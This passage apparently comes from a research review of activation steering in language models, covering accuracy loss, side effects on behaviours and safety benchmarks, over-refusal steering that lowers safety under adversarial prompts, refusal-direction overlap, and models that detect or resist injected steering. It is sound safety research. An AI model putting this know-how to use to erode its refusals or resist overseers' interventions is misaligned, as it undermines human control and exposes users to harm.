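| English: multiple choice | 43.4% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| English: written answers (0–10) | 6.91 | 3.79 | 6.72 |
| Portuguese: multiple choice | 26.2% | 42.8% | 44.0% |
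| Portuguese: written answers (0–10) | 5.79 | 2.64 | 5.92 |
| MMLU, with the English-language steers | 57.58% | 57.06% | 57.29% |

CAA helped Gemma choose the culturally correct option but roughly halved the quality of its written answers. A developer who tested only the multiple-choice questions and MMLU would have seen a large benefit and almost no harm.

### Persona vectors at run time and during training

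Run-time steering could lower MMLU scores, so Anthropic's *Persona vectors* paper proposed steering during fine-tuning instead. This method, called preventative steering, *adds* the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach it that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training builds less of it into the weights. The developer removes the vector after training, so no steering competes with the task when the model answers a user.

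Anthropic reported that this steering caused little or no loss on MMLU. One reader objected that the paper's chart didn't support that claim. By the reader's estimate, a steering strength of 1 lowered the malice score from about 90% to 50%, but also lowered the MMLU score from about 58% to 50%, close to that of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

A co-author of the paper later reported preliminary results from a different experiment that added the malice vector at m = 3 while a model trained on correct medical advice. The model scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 68.8% after the same training without the vector and 72.4% before training. Training reduced medical mistakes from 12% to 4% both with and without the vector. These results show that strong preventative steering needn't reduce accuracy, but the objection still stands because the training data contained no bad trait to prevent.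 The higher starting score also suggests that the model was different from the one in the paper.

Tang and colleagues independently tested preventative steering in three Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points for any one model and trait. However, they tested sycophancy and hallucination, so their results don't address the reader's point about malice. Even at the highest strength, hallucination scores were still 70% or more in every model. MMLU scores may have varied so little partly because the steering had a limited effect.

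For run-time steering, Tang and colleagues measured coherence but not MMLU. At m = 3, trait scores fell below 6% while coherence stayed above 89%, except when they steered Llama against hallucination, where coherence fell to 40%. They applied run-time steering to the original models and preventative steering to models in training, which had far more of each trait to suppress. So we can't use their figures to compare how much each method would lower MMLU accuracy for the same reduction in a trait.

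### Strength and layer

Differences in steering strength probably explain more of the disagreement than any other factor. Braun and colleagues kept the vectors and task fixed, and changing m took the output from almost undamaged to repetitive nonsense. Luo and colleagues' 33-point loss also occurred at the strength with the greatest steering effect.

Moderate steering can reduce accuracy only slightly, even when the model has to write out its reasoning. In *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026), CAA vectors for sentiment lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2 to 5 points in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers usually measured accuracy at the steering strength that gave half of the largest sentiment effect. If accuracy fell by 10 points or more at that strength, they moved on to one with a weaker effect, so their procedure could not have reported a large loss for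 these models.

Bhandari and Wade also steered models toward longer reasoning, with all their vectors scaled to length 1. Runaway and repetitive answers remained rare up to a strength of m = 4 in Mistral, 8 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 200 in Gemma. These limits differ by a factor of 50, mainly because the models' activations differ in length. Dividing each limit by the typical length of an activation at the steered layer gives about 0.4, 0.9, 0.15 and 0.5, which still differ by a factor of about six. Even after this correction, a strength that is safe in one model could cause runaway or repetitive answers in another.

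The choice of layer explains less, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. Bas and Novak steered at layer 15 and found that relevance fell to almost half, while Bhandari and Wade steered at layer 16 and found that GSM8K accuracy fell by a few points. A difference of one layer is unlikely to explain that gap. Layer choice may still matter when the layers are further apart, but a proper test would compare layers at the same steering effect, which neither study did.

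### The source of the vector

Trained steering vectors tend to do less damage than vectors computed as simple averages. YaPO and BiPO, both trained methods, left written answers in English and Portuguese roughly as good as before, with BiPO scoring 7.22 in English. Among the 23 methods Yang and colleagues compared, those with trained steering generally had better trade-offs.

Part of the advantage may come from better calibration of steering strength. Bounhar and colleagues report that CAA's accuracy often collapsed once the multiplier m exceeded about 0.5, while YaPO did best at 1.5 or 2. Training adjusts a vector's length as well as its direction, so a multiplier of 1 already gives a reasonable strength. With CAA, the developer has to find the right strength by hand.

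The same problem affects a finding by Bas and Novak, who report that vectors made from more examples tolerate higher strengths. Their vectors also got shorter as they added examples. A shorter vector at a higher m may give the same push, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean the direction improved.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows that the loss in accuracy can depend heavily on the steering method within a single model. Llama 3.3 70B scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. Steering it toward honesty lowered the score by 3.3 points with one method and 16 points with another. The second method is meant to steer only activations on the dishonest side of a boundary, but this model's activations on neutral text also fall on that side, so the method steered ordinary exam questions too. The same method largely preserved the model's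 abilities when the target was compassion.

### Single letters and written answers

Steering only the latest token has little chance to lower accuracy on a test that asks for one letter, because the model answers after a single edit, whereas a maths solution of 200 tokens involves 200 edits. Bhandari and Wade switched from MMLU to GSM8K for this reason. They had found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength when they steered only the latest token, but fell from 80% to 36% when they steered every token, including the question.

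This explains the contrast in Bounhar and colleagues' results well. But they built the steering vectors for the MMLU test from multiple-choice examples, so the written answers may have involved different vectors or strengths.

A single edit can still change an answer letter or label if the vector makes one more likely, as Yuan and Vlachos's vector did. There is no particular reason for a sentiment vector to make A more likely than B, so it can make written text worse without changing the answer letter.

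Whether a model answers with a letter or in writing doesn't alone determine how much accuracy it loses when steered. Li and colleagues' Llama 2 model lost up to 8.5 points on multiple-choice questions, more than Bhandari and Wade's models lost on written maths.

### How well the trait suits the question

Sprejer and colleagues found that steering models toward styles they already showed when answering MMLU questions, such as professional, analytical and diplomatic, reduced accuracy relatively little. Steering toward humour and emotion, which were almost absent without steering, reduced it much more. These results partly fit what one might expect, that steering a model to be funny would harm an exam answer more than steering it to be concise.

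The size of the change may matter more than how well the trait suits the task. "Educational" suits an exam question, yet it caused the worst loss in the 8B model, while accuracy stayed at 61.4% with "persuasive", which has less to do with exams. Raising humour from 1 to between 4 and 5 on the behaviour scale takes a larger intervention than keeping a professional tone where it is. The prompting results also show that these styles don't inherently prevent correct answers, at least in the milder form that prompting produced.

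The evidence that steering lowers accuracy is clearer when the steer suppresses something the task needs. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge an argument by its logical form and ignore whether its content is believable. The steering made the models much less accurate on factual questions, but accuracy on formal logic often fell less. This is expected, because factual questions depend on the content that the steer suppresses.

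Steering can lower accuracy even when it is chosen to suit the task. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports an attempt to improve answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by steering toward particular reasoning personas in particular paragraphs. Accuracy rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 points in three models, but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning.

### Larger and newer models

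Larger models usually lose less accuracy when steered. Braun and colleagues found that they still wrote coherent and faithful summaries at steering strengths that ruined small models' output. In Sprejer and colleagues' study, the 70B model lost about two thirds as much accuracy as the 8B one, but the researchers didn't match steering strength across the two models, so the default may have been weaker for the larger one. Large models can still lose a lot of accuracy, since the 36.3% score with "motivational" and the 16-point loss with honesty steering both come from 70B models. None of these studies tested a model larger than 70B, and the losses may be quite different in the strongest models of late 2026.

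Resistance may also depend on the kind of task. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) measured how much persona steering changed benchmark scores in either direction. On reasoning tests, including GSM8K, the changes were largest in 7-billion-parameter models and close to noise at 14 billion. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the changes remained large at every size. A developer who tests a larger model only on maths could therefore miss that steering has made it worse at following a requested format.

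## How steering one behaviour changes others

Steering can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways without reducing its task accuracy. For example, a model steered to be more concise may also give fewer examples or refuse fewer harmful requests. Knowledge tests such as MMLU don't detect these changes, so finding them requires scoring many behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to adding security checks to code.

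### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues made a difference-in-means vector for each of 67 behaviours and added it at a middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some vectors didn't reliably change the behaviour they were made for, so the researchers steered with only the remaining 52, 52 and 47 vectors, respectively. They still measured all 67 behaviours.

A behaviour can only change on prompts where it could appear, and a question about sorting a list gives a model little reason to express empathy. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

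For each vector, they first found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed free of obvious degeneration. This keeps side effects apart from the general breakdown that very strong steering causes. They then steered at five strengths across that range, generated four replies per prompt at each strength, and had another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt they fitted a straight line to the scores. The average slope over the 96 prompts is one entry in the cross-effect matrix:

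M(A→B) = average slope of the score for behaviour B against m, when steering behaviour A

Suppose the usable range for an "initiative" vector runs from m = −0.02 to m = 0.02, and the average score for giving examples rises steadily from 1.6 to 2.4 across that range. The slope is 0.8/0.04 = 20, and the total change is 0.8 points. Ong and colleagues report total changes because the usable range differs between vectors. A developer who starts from no steering and uses only the positive half of the range would see about half the reported change.

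Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, depending on the model, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points, but in the two larger models a tenth of the significant effects exceeded about 0.77 points. In a small control test, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007.

One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. Some steers make replies more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation, and others make them terser. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative raised the score for giving examples by 0.91 points, and steering toward minimal answers lowered it by 0.92. To the extent that this pattern holds, we can predict a side effect from how far the steer moves replies toward elaboration and how strongly the measured behaviour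 responds to that shift.

It seems unlikely that the judge simply gave longer replies higher scores for everything. The strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered replies explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, and the pattern in the matrix remained after correcting for reply length. But close to half of the significant effects came mostly from something other than the pattern in the matrix, especially effects on safety behaviours in the two Gemma models.

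All these scores depend on a language model's judgement. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on the replies it re-scored (rank correlation 0.93). But when one researcher rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ratings and the judge's met the preset standard of agreement on only four. The matrix is good evidence that steering changes many behaviours at once, but weaker evidence for the size of any single entry.

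### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

A common quick check for side effects compares two steering vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(v_A, v_B) = (v_A · v_B) / (‖v_A‖·‖v_B‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the vector for concision points partly against the vector for refusal, one would expect steering toward concision to weaken refusal.

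Steering toward behaviour A can affect behaviour B differently from how steering toward B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity between the vectors for A and B is the same in either order, so any forecast based on it gives both effects the same sign and gets one of them wrong for these pairs. Other similarity measures have the same problem because they are also symmetric.

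This can't be the whole reason cosine does badly. A symmetric measure still gets one effect right in each opposite-signed pair, so if it made no other mistakes it would get 87% to 91% of the signs right. Raw cosine fell far short of this limit. When Ong and colleagues tested it on behaviours left out of the fitting, it explained between 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A likely reason is that the angle between two vectors at the steered layer is a poor guide to what the later layers will do with them.

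### Forecasting side effects before steering

The researchers' own forecasting method tries to account for those later layers. It uses only replies from the unsteered model:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered replies per model. Record the activations at the layer where the steer would act and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score each reply on all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour B, fit a linear probe r_B that predicts the judge's score from the activation at the later layer.
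3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the one at the steered layer.
4. Multiply the steering vector v_A by W to estimate how it will look at the later layer, then compare the result with the probe:

forecast(A→B) = (W·v_A) · r_B

A positive number means that steering A should strengthen B, and a negative number means that it should weaken it.

The forecast can differ depending on which behaviour is steered, because it uses that behaviour's steering vector and the other behaviour's probe. As a made-up example, suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Suppose also that W turns them into (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and that the probes for the two behaviours are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Steering toward thoroughness then has a forecast effect on uncertainty disclosure of (1, 1) · (0, 1) = 1, while steering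 toward uncertainty disclosure has a forecast effect on thoroughness of (−1, 2) · (1, 0) = −1. The researchers found this kind of mismatch.

Ong and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one behaviour at a time. They limited the main test to the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine. Across all 67 behaviours, the method's correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.30.

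The forecasts of direction look better. Among the tenth of side effects with the largest forecasts, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would get stronger or weaker 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have scored 50% to 58%. Raw cosine scored 66%, 75% and 67% on the tenth of side effects where it was furthest from zero, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Cosine explains little of the matrix as a whole, but where it is far from zero, it seems to predict direction about as well as the more elaborate method.

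The method's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours that have no working steering vector. It also needs little compute, whereas measuring a full matrix took about 128,000 steered replies per model. But the top tenth of its forecasts included only about a fifth of the largest side effects. A developer could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but a low forecast doesn't justify skipping an important test.

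### Side effects on safety benchmarks

Siu and colleagues looked for side effects with established benchmarks instead of a single judge. Their benchmark, SteeringSafety, combines 18 datasets. In its first version, *SteeringControl* (2025), the targets of steering were bias, harmful generation and hallucination, and the secondary behaviours included sycophancy and commonsense morality. The current version covers nine areas. The researchers steer five of them:

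- refusal of harmful requests, which they reduce on purpose to see what else changes
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question
- intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the text in the prompt
- extrinsic hallucination, which has no basis in the prompt or the training data

The other four are social behaviours (such as sycophancy and favouring a brand), reasoning, honesty about facts and opinions, and moral and political judgement.

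They tested CAA and four other methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. PCA and LAT also add vectors, but take them from the directions in which activations vary most. DIM and ACE find a direction by difference in means, as CAA does, but remove it from the activations instead of adding it. ACE then adds the direction back at the level usual in examples without the behaviour.

Two formulas summarise the results. With y as the score before steering and y′ as the score afterwards, both between 0 and 1,

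effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the datasets for the steered area

entanglement = square root of the average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets

If steering raises the target score from 0.80 to 0.90, it closes half of the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.50. If four other scores change by 0.02, −0.10, 0.04 and 0, entanglement is the root mean square of those changes, √0.003, or about 0.055. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and treats improvements and losses alike, so entanglement measures how much the other scores changed but not whether the changes were harmful.

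Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives a rough measure of the trade-off, which is about 9 in this example. The table shows the method with the best ratio in each case.

| Purpose of steering | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | ACE, 5.96 | ACE, 7.91 | ACE, 9.68 |
| Less hallucination | CAA, 0.04 | PCA, 1.76 | ACE, 1.20 |
| Less bias | LAT, 7.05 | DIM, 5.61 | LAT, 8.37 |

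The high ratios for bias are misleading, because weak steering can still get a high ratio if its side effects are very small. No method closed more than 20% of the gap on bias. Hallucination was even harder to reduce without changing other behaviours, and no method had a worthwhile ratio in Gemma.

Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever area the researchers steered. Average entanglement in those areas was above 10 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models, while in reasoning it stayed below 2. Some individual effects were far larger, with losses of up to 76% on social behaviours. The effect on reasoning was probably small partly because Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of steering layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often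 more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

Some side effects also reversed between models. Steering against intrinsic hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones. Two methods could also have opposite side effects in the same model. Steering Llama against extrinsic hallucination reduced intrinsic hallucination when done with PCA but increased it when done with CAA. A developer can't assume that a result for one model or method will hold for another.

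The score for the target behaviour can hide a side effect of steering. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs. The overall scores didn't show this difference.

### Three kinds of specificity

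A steer is specific if it changes only what it is meant to change. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. A steer has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, and control specificity if it preserves closely related behaviour. It has robustness specificity if it also preserves that related behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, including under prompts written to defeat the behaviour.

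Goyal and Daumé's main example is over-refusal, when a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A user who asks how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play might get a refusal. Steering should make the model answer such requests but still refuse harmful ones. They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the main test, they tried to protect proper refusals, either by including examples of them when building the vectors or by removing the direction for proper refusal from the steering vector.

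The table gives each model's score without steering and the range of changes, in percentage points, across the five methods.

| Model | Answers to harmless requests | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 97% (−10 to +1) | 55% (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 88% (−3 to +5) | 60% (−18 to −5) |
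| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% (+16 to +32) | 95% (−8 to +1) | 92% (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% (+9 to +18) | 92% (+4) | 60% (−16 to −10) |

All the methods reduced over-refusal, and most had little effect on the models' responses to plainly harmful requests. Changes in MMLU, GSM8K and fluency were mostly small and not statistically significant. The exception was a supervised steering vector that lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. However, safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who tested only the usual benchmarks and plainly harmful requests would therefore have approved most of these steers.

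Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on the activations in one layer of Qwen. Harmful requests with adversarial wording lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests may therefore also make it more willing to answer harmful ones with adversarial wording. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a two-dimensional plot of the activations. The researchers had also chosen the steering strength by comparing answers to harmless and plainly harmful requests, so their tuning did not account for adversarial wording.

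They found a similar weakness in a case unrelated to refusal. They steered models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory when the two conflicted. The models still answered well from memory when they had no text, but irrelevant or misleading text distracted them more than before. This matters for steered systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, since some of those documents will be irrelevant.

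### Overlap with the refusal direction

Steering can also weaken refusal when the target behaviour seems unrelated to it. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because the steering vector overlaps with a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

Li and colleagues provide evidence for overlap. Their CAA vectors had little effect on knowledge tests in most of the models they tried, but changed how often the models complied with harmful requests under simple adversarial prompts, raising compliance by as much as 57 points and lowering it by as much as 50. Steering toward claims of self-awareness made the models less safe, while steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them safer. The meaning of the behaviour did not predict these effects well, but the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction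 did. Vectors that pointed against refusal made the models less safe, and cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in five of the six models. It explained almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. The same relationship seemed to hold for harmless requests, where vectors aligned with refusal caused more mistaken refusals.

The regressions appear to rest on only about nine vectors per model, judging by their p-values, and a correlation doesn't prove that the overlap causes the effect. Li and colleagues therefore removed the overlapping part of each vector and steered again. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in safety by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that vectors that oppose the refusal direction may also tend to oppose other directions involved in safety, so the cosine can predict the effect well even though removing one direction leaves most of it in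 place. They add that later layers may recreate the removed part.

Ong and colleagues found no sign that the cosine predicts changes in refusal. Across about 50 vectors per model, the correlations between the cosine and the measured effect on refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, whereas the overlap account predicts a clearly positive correlation. The upper limits of the confidence intervals were between 0.06 and 0.19, which rules out even a moderate positive relationship in their data. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 in the expected direction on Qwen2.5-7B, which Ong and colleagues also tested, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement.

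Li and colleagues counted unsafe answers under adversarial prompts, while Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model treated borderline requests, some of which were harmless. Most of the 67 behaviours are also ordinary ones, such as using analogies, and their vectors may overlap too little with the refusal direction to matter much. Neither paper tests these explanations, but under any of them, a low cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction is not evidence that the steering is safe.

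Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, agree that part of the steering vector causes the damage, but doubt that the standard refusal direction identifies it. Their method, CAST (unrelated to the earlier method of that name), learns a direction to remove from each steering vector. Removing it is meant to restore refusal of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, while keeping the model's outputs on prompts about the target behaviour close to those produced with the original vector.

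The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model answered, over three target behaviours and seven test settings.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard direction undid about 45% of the damage in Qwen 14B but only 13% to 15% in Qwen 7B and Llama. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the damage in Llama and more than reversed it in both Qwen models. The intended effect of steering still averaged 105% of its original size in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama. Mistaken refusals rose by up to about 4 points on a test of harmless requests that sound harmful.

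Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. Their results show that a vector can keep its effect without the loss of safety, but not necessarily that the original vector contained a harmful part. Suppose the original vector is (1, 0) and the learned direction to be removed is (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 0.6, so the method subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). The second coordinate has changed from 0 to −0.48, so removing a learned direction can add a component that the original vector didn't have, possibly one toward refusal. Both Qwen models became safer than they had been without any steering, which suggests that the correction did more than remove damage.

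## When a steered model returns to the task by itself

A steered model sometimes goes off topic, writes that it has made a mistake and returns to the user's question while the steer is still active at the same strength. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. "Endogenous" means that the recovery comes from the model itself.

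In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a sparse-autoencoder latent for lists of body positions. The model replied that the method depends on the position of the body, and recommended standing with the feet together, leaning forward and counting how often one feels a "zap". After similar advice about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and explained probability properly. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second lost points for a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the steering still had some effect.

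### The experiment

The researchers paired 38 "explain how" prompts on everyday subjects, such as folding a fitted sheet or solving quadratic equations, with randomly chosen latents. They excluded the 100 latents most active in unsteered answers to the same prompt and, where the latents had labels, the more abstract half. They steered the model by adding the latent's direction at every token it generated.

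For each latent, they looked for the steering strength m at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Unsteered answers scored about 90. Most steered answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so an average of 30 means roughly two thirds derailed.

The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each reply into attempts wherever the model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt. A reply with more than one attempt counts as a restart, and a restart whose last attempt scores higher than its first counts as a recovery. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 replies and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts improved the answer. The four smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B) restarted in at most 1.2% of replies and recovered in less than 1%.

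Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first, so the difference between the models doesn't depend on the judge. Recovery doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders either, since Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.6% of 278 replies when steered with vectors made from Wikipedia article titles.

None of the 7,892 trials without steering had a restart, so the restarts were a result of steering. But we can't tell from this comparison what triggered them, because the unsteered answers contained nothing to correct.

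### Why recovery peaks at intermediate strength

A model can recover only if its answer goes off topic and it remains coherent enough to correct the answer. Stronger steering makes the answer more likely to go off topic but leaves the model less likely to correct it. In a made-up example, weak steering derails 10% of answers and the model recovers from a tenth of those, so it recovers in 1% of all answers. Moderate steering derails 60% and the model recovers from 6% of those, or 3.6% of all answers. Very strong steering derails every answer, but the model recovers from only 0.5%.

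McKenzie and colleagues tested ten steering strengths around the calibrated level. The recovery rate peaked at 1.0% slightly below that level, while the share of restarts that improved the answer peaked at 83% with somewhat weaker steering. Recovery rates were lower than in the main experiment because every latent got the same strength, which was too high for some and too low for others. Each strength had only about 226 replies, so a 1.0% rate means two or three recoveries, and the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

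### Reacting to the text or to the steer

A restart is evidence against the idea that the prompt and the steer simply add up in log-odds. If they did, each off-topic sentence would act as another example in favour of the steered subject and make a return to the task less likely. The model might be responding to the disturbance in its activations, or just to the mismatch between the question and the text it has written so far.

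To separate the effect of off-topic text from that of active steering, McKenzie and colleagues started the model's reply with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic answer and let it continue without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. When the model was steered throughout on the same prompts, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and active steering seems to hinder restarts. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers needed long off-topic answers and so excluded prompts on which the steered model had restarted early.

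The second control tested why the model stays on topic after a restart. Perhaps a few on-topic sentences are enough to keep it going. The researchers compared three conditions for 447 episodes of recovery, all with the steer active:

| Start of the text | Average score of what followed |
|---|---|
| No added text | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, supplied by the researchers | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

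Supplying on-topic text produced a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that ordinary text continuation can't fully explain the return to the topic. This is reasonable, but the comparison probably overstates how much text continuation leaves unexplained. Every episode of recovery had, by definition, turned out well, whereas the researchers' on-topic openings could lead to good or bad continuations. The model's own correction may also contain an apology that rejects the earlier subject, and that text could help keep it on topic.

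Models can recover from irrelevant text without any steering. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) replaced steps in the written reasoning of nine models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with material such as a random Wikipedia paragraph. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after phrases like "wait" or "let me check", and larger models did so more reliably. Unlike Llama-3.3-70B, these models were specially trained in long reasoning, but the result suggests that a larger model could recover more often simply because it is better at spotting irrelevant text.

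Some evidence suggests that models can also detect steering more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a concept into their activations and asked whether they detected one. In about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection before the concept had appeared in its answer, and then named the concept. In other trials it reported the injection only after starting to write about the concept, as in "amphitheaters wait, that's odd". The second pattern looks more like the restarts in Llama, though nobody had told Llama to look for anything.

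Detecting a steer doesn't necessarily help a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts, and the best model detected 95.5% of them. They then steered five of the fine-tuned models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often than before fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

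### Removing 26 latents

To find latents involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled unsteered answers so that each one followed the wrong prompt. They found 26 latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched prompt-answer pairs, then removed the contribution of all 26 while steering Llama-3.3-70B.

| Condition | Restarts | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
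| 26 selected latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random latents of similar activity removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Removing the selected latents lowered the recovery rate by about a quarter, while first attempts scored about the same as before. Removing random latents had no such effect, which is good evidence that the selected ones contribute to spoken recovery.

It is less clear that the selected latents detect off-topic text. Only about half were more active on mismatched answers. Some have labels related to hesitation or dismay at a mistake, so removing them might make the model less likely to write "wait, I made a mistake" without affecting whether it detects the problem. Together, they were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part of recovered answers as in answers that were correct from the start. A more useful comparison would be with derailed answers that never recovered, since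 off-topic text could activate these latents whether or not a correction follows.

The researchers had found the latents using the same prompts on which they measured recovery, so they repeated the test on 20 new prompts. The recovery rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a reduction of 24%, although the paper's text gives a range of 30% to 45% for all its ablations on these prompts. With about 240 replies per condition, this is a drop from 12 recoveries to 9, which could easily be due to chance.

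### Instructions and fine-tuning

The ablation had a much smaller effect than a line in the prompt telling the model to stop and return to the question if it noticed that it was drifting. With this instruction, restarts in Llama-3.3-70B rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at about half.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples that began off topic, admitted the error and then answered the question, and the researchers trained the model only on the text from the admission onward. As the proportion of these examples increased, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat. On their project page, McKenzie and colleagues report that the recovery rate rose from 0.4% to as much as 18.3%, well above that of the 70B model without this fine-tuning.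 The training examples used the same 38 prompts as the test, so part of this gain may come from the model having seen good answers to them.

### Unspoken corrections

The recovery rate counts only explicit corrections. It excludes replies that drift back to the question without a phrase such as "wait", and replies that stay on topic from the first word despite the steering. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure unannounced recovery with a second judge, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of 3.3 to replies that this judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery, partly because the judge gave credit to answers that had never gone off topic.

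A possible mechanism for silent resistance comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they moved an activation around a circle, passed each point through several layers and measured how far neighbouring points spread apart. Points near a natural activation spread less than points further away, so the layers seem to dampen small disturbances to natural activations. Artificial activations also behaved more like natural ones after passing through more layers.

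If this is right, a weak steer could lose some of its effect without any sign of this in the text. A stronger steer might push the activation into a neighbouring region, where the same dampening would keep it close to the steered behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues found such regions for refusal and compliance in Llama 3 8B, and they could make the model refuse a harmless request by moving a single token's activation into the refusal region. Correction by dampening doesn't require the model to compare its answer with the question.

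### Model size

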